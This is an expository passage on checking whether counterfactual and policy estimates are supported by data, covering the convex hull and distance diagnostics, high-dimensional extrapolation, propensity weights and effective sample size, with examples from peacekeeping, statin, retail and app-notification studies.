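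A distance of 0.3 means that the two rows differ by 30% of a variable's range, averaged across the variables. King and Zeng count an observation as near a counterfactual if the distance between them is less than the data's "geometric variability", which they describe as roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. The geometric variability of the civil war data was 0.11. On average, each counterfactual had 1.3% of the wars nearby, or fewer than two wars. The actual wars had more than 12 times as many neighbors.

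This comparison with the actual wars is useful because the cutoff is only a rule of thumb, and the coding of the variables affects the count. Switching one yes-or-no variable out of 11 moves a row by 1/11, or about 0.09. If an analyst adds an operation to a war that had none, the new row is at least 0.09 from every war without an operation, which is already close to the cutoff of 0.11. Sambanis and Doyle argued that this kind of ceiling on the count made the measure unreliable. King and Zeng answered with an artificial data set of the same size in which every counterfactual has half the data nearby. So there is no general ceiling, but a low count is easier to interpret next to the count for real cases.

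### Why distance leads to disagreement between models

King and Zeng's theorem explains why two models that fit equally well can disagree far from the data. Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the two models' predictions for a proposal x, and let c be the center of the data, or of a large enough cluster of data near x. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The models give about the same prediction at c. Neither has to fit well, as long as neither fits much better than the other.
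- Each model's prediction changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, L₁ for the first model and L₂ for the second. Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*. It has to hold in a convex region containing both the data and x.

To get from g₁(x) to g₂(x), one can follow the first model from x back to c, switch models there, and follow the second model out to x again. The first leg changes the prediction by at most L₁ times the distance, the switch changes it hardly at all, and the last leg changes it by at most L₂ times the distance. Therefore, approximately,

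|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to c

Suppose, as before, that revenue changes by at most $2 billion for each percentage point change in the top rate. Two models that predict the same revenue at 45% can then differ by up to (2 + 2) × 25 = $100 billion at 70%.

This is only an upper limit, so two models may still agree far from the data. The hull doesn't appear in the theorem. The hull test works as a convenient substitute for distance because points outside the hull are usually farther from the data than points inside.

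The Lipschitz condition rules out sudden jumps. King and Zeng consider this a weak requirement, since nearly all the formulas that social scientists use satisfy it. Real policies can still produce jumps, as in the British gilt crisis, when a slightly larger fall in prices could force a pension fund to start selling. An analyst who knows about such a threshold can add a variable that marks when it has been crossed, and the condition can then hold again.

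### Democracy, one step at a time

King and Zeng also applied both checks to the broader question of what would happen if a country became more or less democratic. They used yearly data on countries from the State Failure Task Force, a research group funded by the U.S. government. The variables include trade openness, infant mortality, population density and the share of the population in the military. Because neither check uses an outcome, the results apply to any study with similar variables, whether the outcome is war, growth or the collapse of governments.

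| Imagined change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

A half step toward democracy stays inside the hull much more often than a full one. Direction also matters, because more democracies resemble some autocracy than autocracies resemble some democracy. The results for individual countries also match common sense. An autocratic Canada and a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996 are both outside the hull. A return to autocracy in Poland in 1990, which many people feared at the time, is inside.

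A reform can move out of the hull as a country changes. In the early to mid-1990s, turning Haiti from a partial into a full democracy was an interpolation. By 1996, conditions there had worsened so much that the same reform was an extrapolation.

All these counterfactuals change the form of government and hold everything else fixed, which is often unrealistic because democracy may, for example, make a country richer. King and Zeng suggest asking instead about changes that normally go together, such as a move to democracy combined with a rise in GDP. This brings the counterfactual closer to the data, but the answer no longer isolates the effect of democracy.

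### Three tax proposals by hand

An invented example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose in five past years, a government's top tax rate (in percent) and its yearly transfer to a poor household (in thousands of dollars) were (30, 5), (35, 8), (40, 12), (45, 15) and (50, 20). Ministers are considering three new combinations.

| Proposal | Inside both ranges | Inside the hull | Gower distance to nearest year | Mahalanobis distance |
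|---|---|---|---|---|
| (32, 18) | Yes | No | 0.40 | 22.8 |
| (55, 22) | No | No | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| (40, 12.2) | Yes | Yes | 0.007 | 0.4 |

For (40, 12.2), the hull test gives weights of 0.2 on the first year, 0.6 on the third and 0.2 on the last. With these weights, the rates average 6 + 24 + 10 = 40 and the transfers average 1 + 7.2 + 4 = 12.2.

No weights can produce (55, 22), because an average of the five rates can't exceed 50. No weights can produce (32, 18) either. The transfer minus 0.75 times the rate is −17.5 or lower in all five years, so it is −17.5 or lower for any weighted average of them. For (32, 18) it is 18 − 24 = −6. At a rate of 32%, the hull contains only transfers between 6.2 and 6.5.

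The Mahalanobis distance d of a proposal x from the mean m of the data is given by

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

where S is the covariance matrix, a table of the variables' variances and of how they vary together. With two variables, the same number comes from a simpler sum. The mean rate is 40 and its variance is 62.5. The mean transfer is 12, and the best-fitting line has the transfer rising by 0.74 for each point on the rate. The five transfers lie very close to this line, with a variance around it of only 0.275. Then

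d² = (rate − 40)² / 62.5 + (transfer − transfer on the line)² / 0.275

For (32, 18), the line gives a transfer of 12 − 8 × 0.74 = 6.08, so the proposal is 11.92 above the line. The two terms are 1.0 and 516.7, and d, the square root of their sum, is 22.8. For (55, 22), the line gives 23.1 and the terms are 3.6 and 4.4, so d is about 2.8.

The first proposal combines values seen before in a way that breaks the past pattern of low taxes with low transfers. The second goes beyond every past value but nearly continues the pattern. The Gower distance ignores the correlation between variables, so it places the first proposal only about twice as far away as the second, while the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, places it eight times as far. If the data followed a normal distribution, the Mahalanobis distance d would also give a density ratio, because the density at that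 distance would be exp(−d²/2) times the density at the mean. For the second proposal, this ratio would be about 2%.

Five observations are too few for much confidence in these distances. The large distance depends on the variance of 0.275, which is small only because the five points happen to lie almost on a line. If the transfer in the middle year had been 14 instead of 12, the distance of (32, 18) would be 11.2. If the data contained one more year, at (30, 20), the distance would fall to 1.5, and the proposal would also be inside the hull. With as many variables as observations, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

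Nor does the short distance of the second proposal show that taxpayers would respond to a rate of 55% as they did to 50%.

### Random samples that fail the test

In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008), Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides argued that the hull test is too strict. In Monte Carlo simulations, they repeatedly generated random data in which cases with and without the policy came from the same population, so the two groups were comparable on average. Many of the counterfactuals still fell outside the hull, and the share rose with fewer observations or more variables. They proposed judging a counterfactual by the support of the population instead of the support of the sample.

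King and Zeng's reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, objects that researchers almost never know the population. Suppose the observed values of a variable are 0, 1 and 3. An analyst who assumes a Poisson distribution, which allows any whole number from zero up, would have to treat 200 as supported. Under a normal distribution, every number is supported, so no counterfactual would count as an extrapolation.

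The reply also reruns the simulations and measures how far each case is from the nearest case in the other group. This distance grows with fewer observations or more variables, as does the share outside the hull. King and Zeng conclude that the test correctly detects sparse data. If each of ten variables has only ten groups of values, there are 10 billion combinations, and 1,000 observations would leave almost all of them empty.

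Both sides have a point because they have different goals. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, so a randomized trial can give an unbiased estimate of a policy's average effect even if no counterfactual is inside the hull. King and Zeng accept that discarding cases outside the hull is wasteful when the variables are unrelated to who received the policy. But the UN did not assign its operations at random, so the peacekeeping estimate relies on a formula to adjust for differences between the wars. King and Zeng showed how much the estimate depends on that formula.

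Sambanis and Doyle had also claimed that with 122 observations and 11 variables, no point would ever pass the convex hull test. King and Zeng disproved this with an artificial data set in which all 122 counterfactuals pass. They also tested real data from an experiment on attitudes to international trade. In the full sample of 942 people, 98.7% of the counterfactuals were inside the hull, compared with 78.7% in a random sample of 122 of them and 50% in a sample of 22. The questions and the population were the same in all three samples, so the result depends on sample size, although points can pass the test in a small data set.

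### When every new point is outside

The problem becomes much worse with hundreds or thousands of variables. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new observation almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones, even if it comes from the same source. A point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the data in at least one direction, and every added variable creates more directions.

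A theorem covers points scattered evenly in a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to be inside the convex hull of the observations if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certain to be outside if there are fewer. That threshold is about 26,000 observations for 40 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100.

Real data behave similarly. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small color photographs, 50,000 for training image classifiers and 10,000 for testing them. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained neural network to turn each photograph into 512 numbers, then picked some of those numbers at random. When they picked 10, 92% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30.

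Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test images lie from the convex hull of the training images. Each image was represented by its 3,072 pixel color values, and every test image fell outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units from it. For comparison, the hull is 13,621 units across at its widest, and two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. Yousefzadeh describes the distances as too large to dismiss as noise but not very large, and finds that random points would be much farther away.

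Image classifiers often do well on such images, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform. This is a serious objection to using the hull test with many variables, but it isn't a reason to trust the peacekeeping estimate. The test images came from the same process as the training images, and researchers could check the classifiers' answers against the correct labels. Neither is true of an untried policy. The hull test was also informative for small tables, since almost all the counterfactuals passed in the trade experiment and none did in the peacekeeping study.

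Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that the convex hull test is useless when there are more variables than observations. Two points in a room define only a line, and three only a flat triangle. In the same way, 200 quarters of data on 500 economic variables occupy a thin slice of the space, so a new quarter will almost certainly fall outside it.

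An analyst can check whether the hull test is informative by leaving out each real observation in turn and testing it against the rest. In the tax example, four of the five actual years would fail, so failing the test doesn't distinguish either proposal from an ordinary year. The proposal at (32, 18) still differs from an ordinary year in its distance from the pattern.

### Fewer variables, distance to the hull and larger hulls

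Sambanis and Doyle pointed out that the easiest way to pass the test is to drop variables. King and Zeng answered that dropping a variable that matters makes the estimate wrong, so researchers have to choose the variables before running the test, based on their knowledge of the subject.

Variables that move together can solve this problem, but only if they confine the data to a flat region with few dimensions, such as a line or a plane. Balestriero and colleagues generated data that varied in only four directions within a larger space, and adding more dimensions to that space made no difference to how often new points fell inside the hull. They also generated data along a single curve that bent through many dimensions. New points from that curve still landed outside the hull, even though one number was enough to give a point's position on the curve. The chance of landing inside the hull depends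 on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat region that contains the data.

Plotting the data in two dimensions can also mislead. No corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the other corners. When Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular visualization methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube, the plots did not preserve this property.

Another response is to replace the yes or no with a distance to the hull. Yousefzadeh finds the weighted average of observations closest to the new point, under the same conditions on the weights as in the hull test. In the tax example, the
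closest point in the hull to (55, 22) is the last year, (50, 20), at a distance of 5.4. The proposal (32, 18) is 9.2 from the hull. Both distances would change if transfers were measured in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands. The Gower and Mahalanobis distances don't depend on the units.

Optimization researchers often use a computer to find the action with the best predicted result, and the computer may choose one far from the data, where the prediction is badly wrong. Restricting the search to the hull is one safeguard, and some researchers enlarge the hull by a fixed margin so that it isn't too strict. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2025) propose a hull that includes the outcome as an extra variable, so that an action is allowed only if the action and its predicted result, taken together, are a weighted average of past actions and their results.

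In their illustration, the true cost of an action x is (x − 1.75)², so the best action is 1.75. The data contain the actions 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3, and the model is a straight line. Within the ordinary hull, the lowest predicted cost is about 0.09, at x = 1, where the true cost is 0.56. The extended hull excludes this point because no mixture of past results combines an action of 1 with such a low cost. The lowest predicted cost is then 0.28, at about x = 1.37, where the true cost is 0.14.

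Zhu and Burer compared the methods in 37,800 computer experiments on seven test functions with 2 to 10 variables. The ordinary hull was only sometimes better than keeping each variable within its observed range. Depending on the function and sampling method, its median prediction error was between 42% and 103% of the error with ranges alone. The extended hull had a smaller error than the ordinary hull in over 60% of the experiments. Enlarging the extended hull by a margin usually increased the error.

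The extended hull excludes any new policy that the model predicts will outperform everything in the data, because a weighted average of past results can't be better than the best of them. It also requires outcome data, whereas an analyst can run King and Zeng's checks before collecting any.

### Holes inside the hull

A proposal can be inside the hull and still have no data near it. Suppose the top tax rate was 30% for ten years and 50% for another ten, and the proposal is 40%. The proposal is inside the hull because it equals the two rates weighted by one half each, and its Mahalanobis distance is zero because 40% is the mean. Only the Gower distance shows the gap, since every observation is 0.5 away from the proposal.

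An analyst who interpolates across a hole in the data must assume that nothing unusual happens inside it. King and Zeng give the example of estimating foreign aid to countries with two natural disasters in a year from data on countries with one or three. If aid changes smoothly with the number of disasters, the answer is probably not far outside the range of the other two. Tax revenue may not change smoothly with the tax rate. If business owners incorporate their firms only when the rate passes 42%, revenue at 40% could be higher than at either 30% or 50%, and the 20 years of data would not show it.

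Philip Schrodt raised this objection in a comment on King and Zeng's work. They replied that they had already mentioned such holes, and that points inside the hull but far from the data make up a tiny fraction of all possible counterfactuals. This is true if every logically possible value counts equally, because the space outside the hull is unbounded. But governments seldom consider values as extreme as a 4,000% tax rate. Among the proposals they do consider, the fraction could be much larger, especially where past policies fall into a few distinct groups.

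Holes also become more common with more variables. In the example with ten variables and 10 billion combinations, 1,000 observations can occupy at most one combination in ten million, so almost any point inside the hull will be in an empty cell. Where holes are a concern, King and Zeng suggest also treating a counterfactual as unsupported unless enough observations lie within a Gower distance of about 0.1 of it.

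## Medical and retail data: were the proposed actions ever taken in comparable cases?

Hospitals and retailers often have records of thousands or millions of cases, enough to estimate how likely a case with given characteristics was to receive the proposed action. This probability is the *propensity score*. For a policy that takes the action everywhere, overlap means that every kind of case has a score above zero. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026), which studies when to move patients out of intensive care, includes the simplest check of this condition. Wherever the proposed policy would discharge a patient, the records must contain at least one patient in the same state whom a clinician discharged.

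A score can be above zero and still be too low to be useful. To estimate the average outcome if every case received the action, analysts commonly take the cases that did receive it and weight each by one divided by its score. This weight is the density ratio for actions. A case with a score of 0.2 counts as five, because it represents itself and four similar cases that did not receive the action.

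### A subsidy for rich and poor regions

Suppose a government tried a subsidy in 100 of 500 rich regions and 5 of 500 poor ones, and now proposes it for all 1,000. The scores are 0.2 and 0.01, so the weights are 5 and 100.

Analysts usually start with separate histograms of the scores for cases with and without the action, and look for ranges where one group is rare or missing. Here, 5 subsidized regions and 495 others have a score of 0.01. Analysts then check the largest weights. Each of the five poor regions makes up a tenth of the weighted total, so one unusual region could change the result a lot.

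A third check is *balance*, which means that the weighted groups have similar characteristics. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (mean with the action − mean without) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two groups. Analysts often aim for an SMD below 0.1. Before weighting, 95% of the subsidized regions are rich, compared with 45% of the others, which gives an SMD of 1.3. After weighting, both groups are half rich and the SMD is zero.

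The fourth is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative as the weighted sample:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights of the 105 subsidized regions add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 52,500, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 52,500, or about 19. Balance is perfect, but the estimate is about as noisy as one from 19 regions.

Large weights can bias estimates as well as make them noisy. *Living forwards or understanding backwards?* (2026) reports a simulation in which weighted estimates of a treatment's delayed effects were biased when a few large weights dominated, even though the data identified those effects. G-estimation, which models the treatment's effect instead of relying on inverse weights, stayed stable.

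Now suppose no poor region received the subsidy. The data then do not identify its effect in poor regions, but some diagnostics improve. Each of the 100 subsidized regions has a weight of 5, so the largest weight falls from 100 to 5 and the effective sample size rises from 19 to 100. An analyst who looks only at the rich regions sees no warning. Comparing the weighted sample with all 1,000 regions reveals the problem, because the sample contains no poor regions and its weights add up to 500 instead of 1,000.

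### Ten years on statins

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe lack of overlap in British health records. Their model predicts a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease under different treatments. One way to check such a model is to follow people only while they stick to a given treatment, and weight those who remain to represent everybody. The model's predictions were inaccurate by this check.

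The fault could have been in the model or in the check. To find out which, the researchers used the same kind of weights to estimate the effect of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that trials have shown to reduce cardiovascular risk. The risk with statins divided by the risk without them should therefore be below 1.

Each person's weight was the product of three other weights. One adjusted for whether the person was taking statins at the start, another for whether they kept to that choice, and the third for whether they stayed in the records. The researchers calculated the results for both the whole cohort of about 9.9 million people and a restricted cohort with better overlap.

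| Cohort and years of follow-up | ESS without statins | ESS with statins | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, 1 year | 7,338,860 | 1,360 | 1.80 |
| Whole, 3 years | 1,828 | 538 | 1.57 |
| Whole, 5 years | 121 | 354 | 1.57 |
| Whole, 10 years | 1 | 18 | 28.5 |
| Restricted, 1 year | 1,688,837 | 108,284 | 1.72 |
| Restricted, 3 years | 960,587 | 99,539 | 1.52 |
| Restricted, 5 years | 339,122 | 85,923 | 1.43 |
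| Restricted, 10 years | 58,511 | 31,748 | 1.28 |

After ten years, the 9,545,467 people who started without statins had an effective sample size of one. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to this type of analysis, recommends separate figures for each treatment and length of follow-up because an acceptable overall figure can hide a nearly empty group late in the study.

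Sperrin and colleagues also calculated the effective sample size for each of the three weights alone, which showed that the loss came mainly from the weights for staying off statins. Among people without statins at the start, those weights left an effective sample of six people at ten years, compared with 8.3 million for the weights for starting treatment and 5.0 million for the weights for staying in the records. Doctors tend to start treating the patients most at risk, so few high-risk people go untreated for ten years. A related analysis followed people who began on neither statins nor blood pressure drugs and stopped counting them once they started either. This removed about 15% of the follow-up time but about half of the cardiovascular events.

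Among people on statins, the main loss of effective sample size came at the beginning. The weights for already taking statins reduced 354,098 people to an effective sample size of 2,655, whereas the weights for staying on statins left an effective sample size of 309,124.

The relative risk of 28.5 resulted from an effective sample of one. The largest weight in the untreated group was about 826 million, while the median was 2. The person with that weight must have had no cardiovascular event, because the estimated risk without statins was only 0.06%. A second estimator divides by the number of people instead of the sum of the weights, so a huge weight on somebody without an event does not affect it. It gave a relative risk of 0.78, close to the hazard ratio of 0.73 that Sperrin and colleagues derived from published studies. The same estimator gave 1.05 in the restricted cohort, so an analyst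 who saw only the 0.78 might have trusted it too much.

The restricted cohort included only people for whom four estimated probabilities all exceeded 1%: being on statins at the start, being off them at the start, keeping to that initial treatment status, and staying in the records. These requirements removed 72% of the people who were not on statins at the start and 2% of those who were. Nearly all the removals came from the two requirements about treatment at the start. The requirements about keeping to treatment status and staying in the records excluded only about 4,500 more people without statins, but they lowered the ten-year relative risk from 1.40 to 1.28.

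The restricted results are far more stable, but their direction is still wrong. The one-year estimate has the most support and is also the furthest from the trials, so a lack of overlap can't fully explain the discrepancy. Sperrin and colleagues suspect confounding. People already on statins may have started years earlier, for reasons that their later records do not show. None of these diagnostics can detect such unrecorded differences. The researchers concluded that they could not use the check to determine whether their model was wrong.

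Restricting the cohort helped less with blood pressure drugs, which doctors prescribe largely when a patient's blood pressure passes a threshold. At ten years, the 854,167 treated people in the restricted cohort had an effective sample size of 929. The relative risk was 0.65 with one formula for the weights and 1.33 when the formula also let each characteristic's influence vary with age. Even with millions of patients, the estimate showed the same model dependence that King and Zeng found in the peacekeeping data.

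### Prices of popular and niche products

A large effective sample size can be misleading too. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence*, simulated a retailer that estimates inflation from the products whose prices it tracks. The action here is tracking a product, and the aim is to learn what inflation the retailer would find if it tracked every product. Of 100,000 products, the 20,000 most popular had inflation of about 2% and the other 80,000, the niche products, had about 10%, so the true average was 8.4%. The retailer tracked each popular product with a probability of 90% and each niche product with a probability of 1%. This gave it about 18,000 popular products and 800 niche ones, with an unweighted average inflation of 2.34%.

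Ghose Chowdhury used logistic regression to estimate the propensity scores from each product's sales rank. The largest weight was 681,289 times the median, and the effective sample size was 93, or 0.5% of the tracked products. *Clipping* the weights at the 95th percentile, which means lowering every weight above that limit to the limit, reduced the largest weight to 1.75 times the median and raised the effective sample size to 93.5%. But the estimate of inflation was then 2.55%, hardly better than with no correction, and the SMD for sales rank had fallen only from 2.42 to 2.20.

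The diagnostics gave different results because effective sample size measures how even the weights are, while balance measures whether the weighted groups resemble each other. Effective sample size reaches 100% whenever all weights are equal, however unrepresentative the sample. Clipping makes weights more even by undoing part of the correction. Here it undid most of the correction, because niche products were only about 4% of those tracked and the limit applied to the top 5% of weights. The clipped weights represented about 26,000 products instead of 100,000.

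Ghose Chowdhury blames a lack of overlap, noting that weighting failed even when the formula included the exact rank at which the tracking probability changed. The typical error was 6.061 percentage points, compared with 6.060 without weighting. But clipping explains this result too. With the right formula, every niche product has a larger weight than any popular one, so the clipping limit falls among the popular products' weights and removes the whole difference between the two groups.

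The true tracking probabilities would have given weights of about 1.1 and 100, a ratio of 90 to 1. The ratio of 681,289 to 1 came mostly from the formula, which makes the odds of tracking fall by the same proportion with every step down the ranking. The largest weight implies an estimated probability of about one in 870,000 for a product whose true probability was one in 100. Without clipping, the true weights would have made the sample represent 20,000 popular and 80,000 niche products and put inflation at about 8.4%. The effective sample size would have been about 1,250, or 7% of the tracked products. Ghose Chowdhury advises against weighting when this percentage is below 50%, so following that advice would have meant rejecting the correct weights.

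Another method, *stratification*, gave 8.38%. It divided the products into five groups by rank, averaged the tracked products in each, and then averaged the groups. Stratification requires some overlap, although Ghose Chowdhury recommends it on the grounds that it requires none. There was some overlap here, since each of the four niche groups contained about 200 tracked products. In another scenario, the tracking probability fell smoothly with rank and was below one in a million by rank 60,000, so the lower groups had almost no tracked products. Stratification was then off by at least 1.35 percentage points, and weighting by at least 3.87.

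### More characteristics, less overlap

Adding characteristics to reduce confounding leaves fewer cases of each type. In the subsidy example, three yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a region has a port, split the poor regions into eight types. The five subsidized poor regions can belong to at most five of those types.

More data help, unless the extra characteristics really do separate the two groups. Suppose half of all regions received the subsidy, and an analyst wants every score to be between 0.03 and 0.97. No combination of characteristics can then be more than 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times as common in one group as in the other. A characteristic that 60% of subsidized regions and 50% of the others have is 1.2 times as common among the subsidized. If 20 such characteristics are independent within each group, the ratios multiply, so the combination of all 20 is 1.2²⁰, or about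 38, times as common among the subsidized, and a region with all 20 has a score above 0.97. Overlap can persist as characteristics are added only if the later ones differ less and less between the groups or mostly repeat the earlier ones.

The share of cases with extreme scores can grow quickly with the number of characteristics. If the characteristics are independent and normally distributed, and the two groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation on each, 8% of cases score below 0.03 or above 0.97 with 10 characteristics. The share is 79% with 50 characteristics and 97% with 100.

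Estimated scores can also become extreme when the true ones are not. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study analyses that adjust for written text, such as doctors' notes. They simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden factor, with good overlap between treated and untreated cases at every value of that factor. The analyst saw only many imperfect indicators of the factor, much as the words in a note are indicators of a patient's condition. Many estimated scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97, and their share rose with the number of indicators.

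These extreme scores were estimation errors. The treatment depended only on the hidden factor, so the true probability given the indicators is an average of the probabilities given the factor, and it can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. But with enough indicators, a formula can separate the treated from the untreated cases in a particular sample partly by chance. Zhang and Cai distinguish this from a true failure of positivity, because the data still identify the effect and only the estimate becomes unstable.

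If the scores are extreme because the formula fits noise, using fewer characteristics can restore overlap with little downside. Zhang and Cai's method searches for a small set of words sufficient to adjust for confounding, and it improved overlap in a study of hospital patients with sepsis. An analyst can also drop a characteristic that influenced who received the action but has no other connection to the outcome, such as a minister's friendship with a region's governor. A characteristic that affects both who received the action and the outcome has to stay, even if it ruins the overlap. Zhang and Cai's test can show that a set of words is inadequate, but a set that passes may still be inadequate.

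### Dropping cases or changing the policy

A common remedy for poor overlap is *trimming*, or dropping the cases with extreme scores. Sperrin and colleagues preferred it to clipping, which keeps cases that the data can't inform and understates their weight. Another remedy is to change the policy to stay closer to what happened in the data. An "incremental" policy raises or lowers the odds of an action by a fixed proportion, and a "feasible" one replaces each poorly supported action with the nearest well-supported one.

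In the subsidy example, trimming would remove the poor regions and leave an estimate for only the rich ones. An incremental policy might double every region's odds of receiving the subsidy. The expected number of subsidized regions would then rise from 100 to about 167 among the rich and from 5 to about 10 among the poor. The weights would be 1.7 for subsidized rich regions and 2.0 for subsidized poor ones, and the effective sample size would be almost the full 105. The method would work even if no poor region had received the subsidy, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero.

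The objection to both remedies is that neither estimate answers the government's question, which was about a subsidy for every region. Koo and colleagues point out that such changes alter the scientific question, so researchers then have to ask whether the new one is still worth answering.

How serious this is depends on the decision. The people Sperrin and colleagues removed mostly had less than a 1% chance of being on statins, and a doctor may never need to decide whether to prescribe statins for someone like them. Sperrin and colleagues also assume that statins work about equally well for everyone, in which case the restricted and full cohorts would give similar results. Neither argument helps with the subsidy if its main purpose is to develop poor regions, because trimming would then discard exactly the cases the government cares about. An incremental policy may be useful to a government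 that plans to expand the program gradually, but not to one about to pass a law covering everybody.

A third option is to keep the question and accept a range as the answer. If the subsidy raises employment by 4 percentage points in rich regions, and an analyst assumes its effect in poor regions is between −2 and 10 points, the average effect over all regions is between 1 and 7 points. Koo and colleagues calculate such ranges from their limit on how fast outcomes can change, even where the data technically identify the answer but contain few nearby observations. In their pesticide study, this method and a standard analysis that assumed positivity led to different conclusions about whether a poorly supported change in exposure would affect women's risk of high blood pressure.

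## The Drink Less trial: density ratios for a policy followed day after day

Many policies involve an action every day, and each action can change the circumstances of the next. Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, is a convenient example because a computer chose the actions at random with known probabilities. Unlike in the statin records, no hidden factors influenced who received an action.

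*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which began in January 2020. At 8 p.m. on each of 30 days, the app sent a user nothing with probability 0.40, a message from a new collection with probability 0.30, or the standard reminder to fill in a drinking diary with probability 0.30. The outcome was whether the user opened the app between 8 and 9 p.m. The 349 users opened it on 3.6% of evenings without a notification, 12.2% of evenings with a new message and 13.1% of evenings with the standard reminder.

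These figures give the effect of one notification on one evening. They do not show what a different rule would achieve if the app followed it every evening, because users might tire of daily messages, or a message today might make them more likely to use the app tomorrow. Wei reanalyzed the data to answer that question.

### Fifteen evenings in a row

Suppose the proposed policy always sends a new notification. An evening on which the app sent one has a density ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and every other evening has a ratio of zero. To evaluate all 15 evenings, the analyst can take the ratio of the probabilities of a user's whole history under the two policies. The user's reactions have the same probability under both, given everything that happened before, so they cancel. The ratio for the whole history is therefore the product of the 15 daily ratios, which is (1/0.3)¹⁵, or about 70 million,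 if the app sent a new notification every evening.

Only one user in 70 million would receive a new notification 15 times in a row by chance. In a trial with 349 users, almost certainly every user has a weight of zero, so there is nothing to average. Shorter periods do not help much. Over five evenings, a user who receives a new notification every time has a weight of 412, and the trial would contain 0.85 such users on average.

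The effective sample size shrinks more slowly with each day under a milder policy. The *chi-square divergence*, χ², measures how uneven the weights are. It is the average squared density ratio in the data, minus 1. For n observations, the effective sample size is about n/(1 + χ²), as Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) explain in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, so the effective share of the sample is about 1/(1 + χ²).

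If the daily ratios are independent, 1 + χ² for a whole history is the daily value raised to the power of the number of days. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, identify this exponential growth as a central difficulty in comparing processes over time. Suppose a policy sends nothing with probability 0.30, a new notification with probability 0.40 and the standard one with probability 0.30. The daily value is

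0.30²/0.40 + 0.40²/0.30 + 0.30²/0.30 = 1.058

After 15 evenings the effective share is still 43%, but after 100 it is 0.3%.

### Weighting evenings instead of histories

The analyst can avoid the long product by considering only how often each combination of state and action occurs. Let Pₜ(s) be the probability of state s on day t under the proposed policy, π(a|s) the probability that the policy takes action a in that state, and r(s, a) the average reward that follows. Here the reward is 1 if the user opens the app and 0 otherwise. The average reward on day t is the sum of Pₜ(s) × π(a|s) × r(s, a) over all states and actions.

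Weighting day t by (1 − γ)γᵗ and adding up the days turns Pₜ(s) into the discounted state distribution d(s). In the data, the same combination occurs with frequency p(s) × b(a|s), where b(a|s) is the known probability of the action. So if each recorded evening has the weight

w(s, a) = [d(s)/p(s)] × [π(a|s)/b(a|s)]

the weighted average reward in the data equals the discounted average reward under the proposed policy. The weight contains one action ratio instead of 15, because it doesn't matter how the user reached the current state.

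Wei's description of the state includes how many of the previous three days had a notification, capped at two. The ratios for this part of the state can be calculated exactly from probability theory. The table compares the randomized policy with one that always sends a new notification, using γ = 0.7 and starting from the randomized policy's usual mix of states.

| Recent days with a notification | Share in the data | Share under the proposed policy | State ratio | Weight if the app sent a new notification |
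|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.120 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 1.33 | 4.4 |

The largest weight is 4.4 instead of 70 million, and the effective share is 25%. The total variation distance between the two state distributions is 0.21. The general limit based on differences in actions is 1.63, which is uninformative.

An effective share of 25% makes a confidence interval roughly twice as wide as the same number of observations from the proposed policy itself would. In one of Wei's simulations, lowering the probability of the best action in the data from 0.50 to 0.15 made the intervals about 1.8 times as wide, which fits the same square-root rule because 1.8 is about the square root of 0.50/0.15.

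### What the shorter formula assumes

The product of daily ratios allows a user's whole history to affect what happens next. The state-action ratio replaces that history with the current state, so it needs several further assumptions:

- Once the analyst knows the state and the action, earlier events do not help predict the reward or the next state.
- Users in the same state respond in the same way on day 16 as on day 29.
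- For Wei's version, the randomized policy produces the same mix of states every day.
- The data include every combination of state and action that the proposed policy would produce, often enough to keep the average squared weight finite.

The state also includes whether the user opened the app before 8 p.m. that day and on how many of the previous three days they opened it. This makes 18 states, or 54 combinations of state and action. The state reflects irritation that builds up over two weeks of messages only through its effect on recent use.

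It is also doubtful that the mix of states stays constant. In Bell and colleagues' data, 232 of the 349 users went at least seven days in a row without using the app. Wei drops the first 14 days, which excludes the period just after installation, but users could still gradually stop using the app after that.
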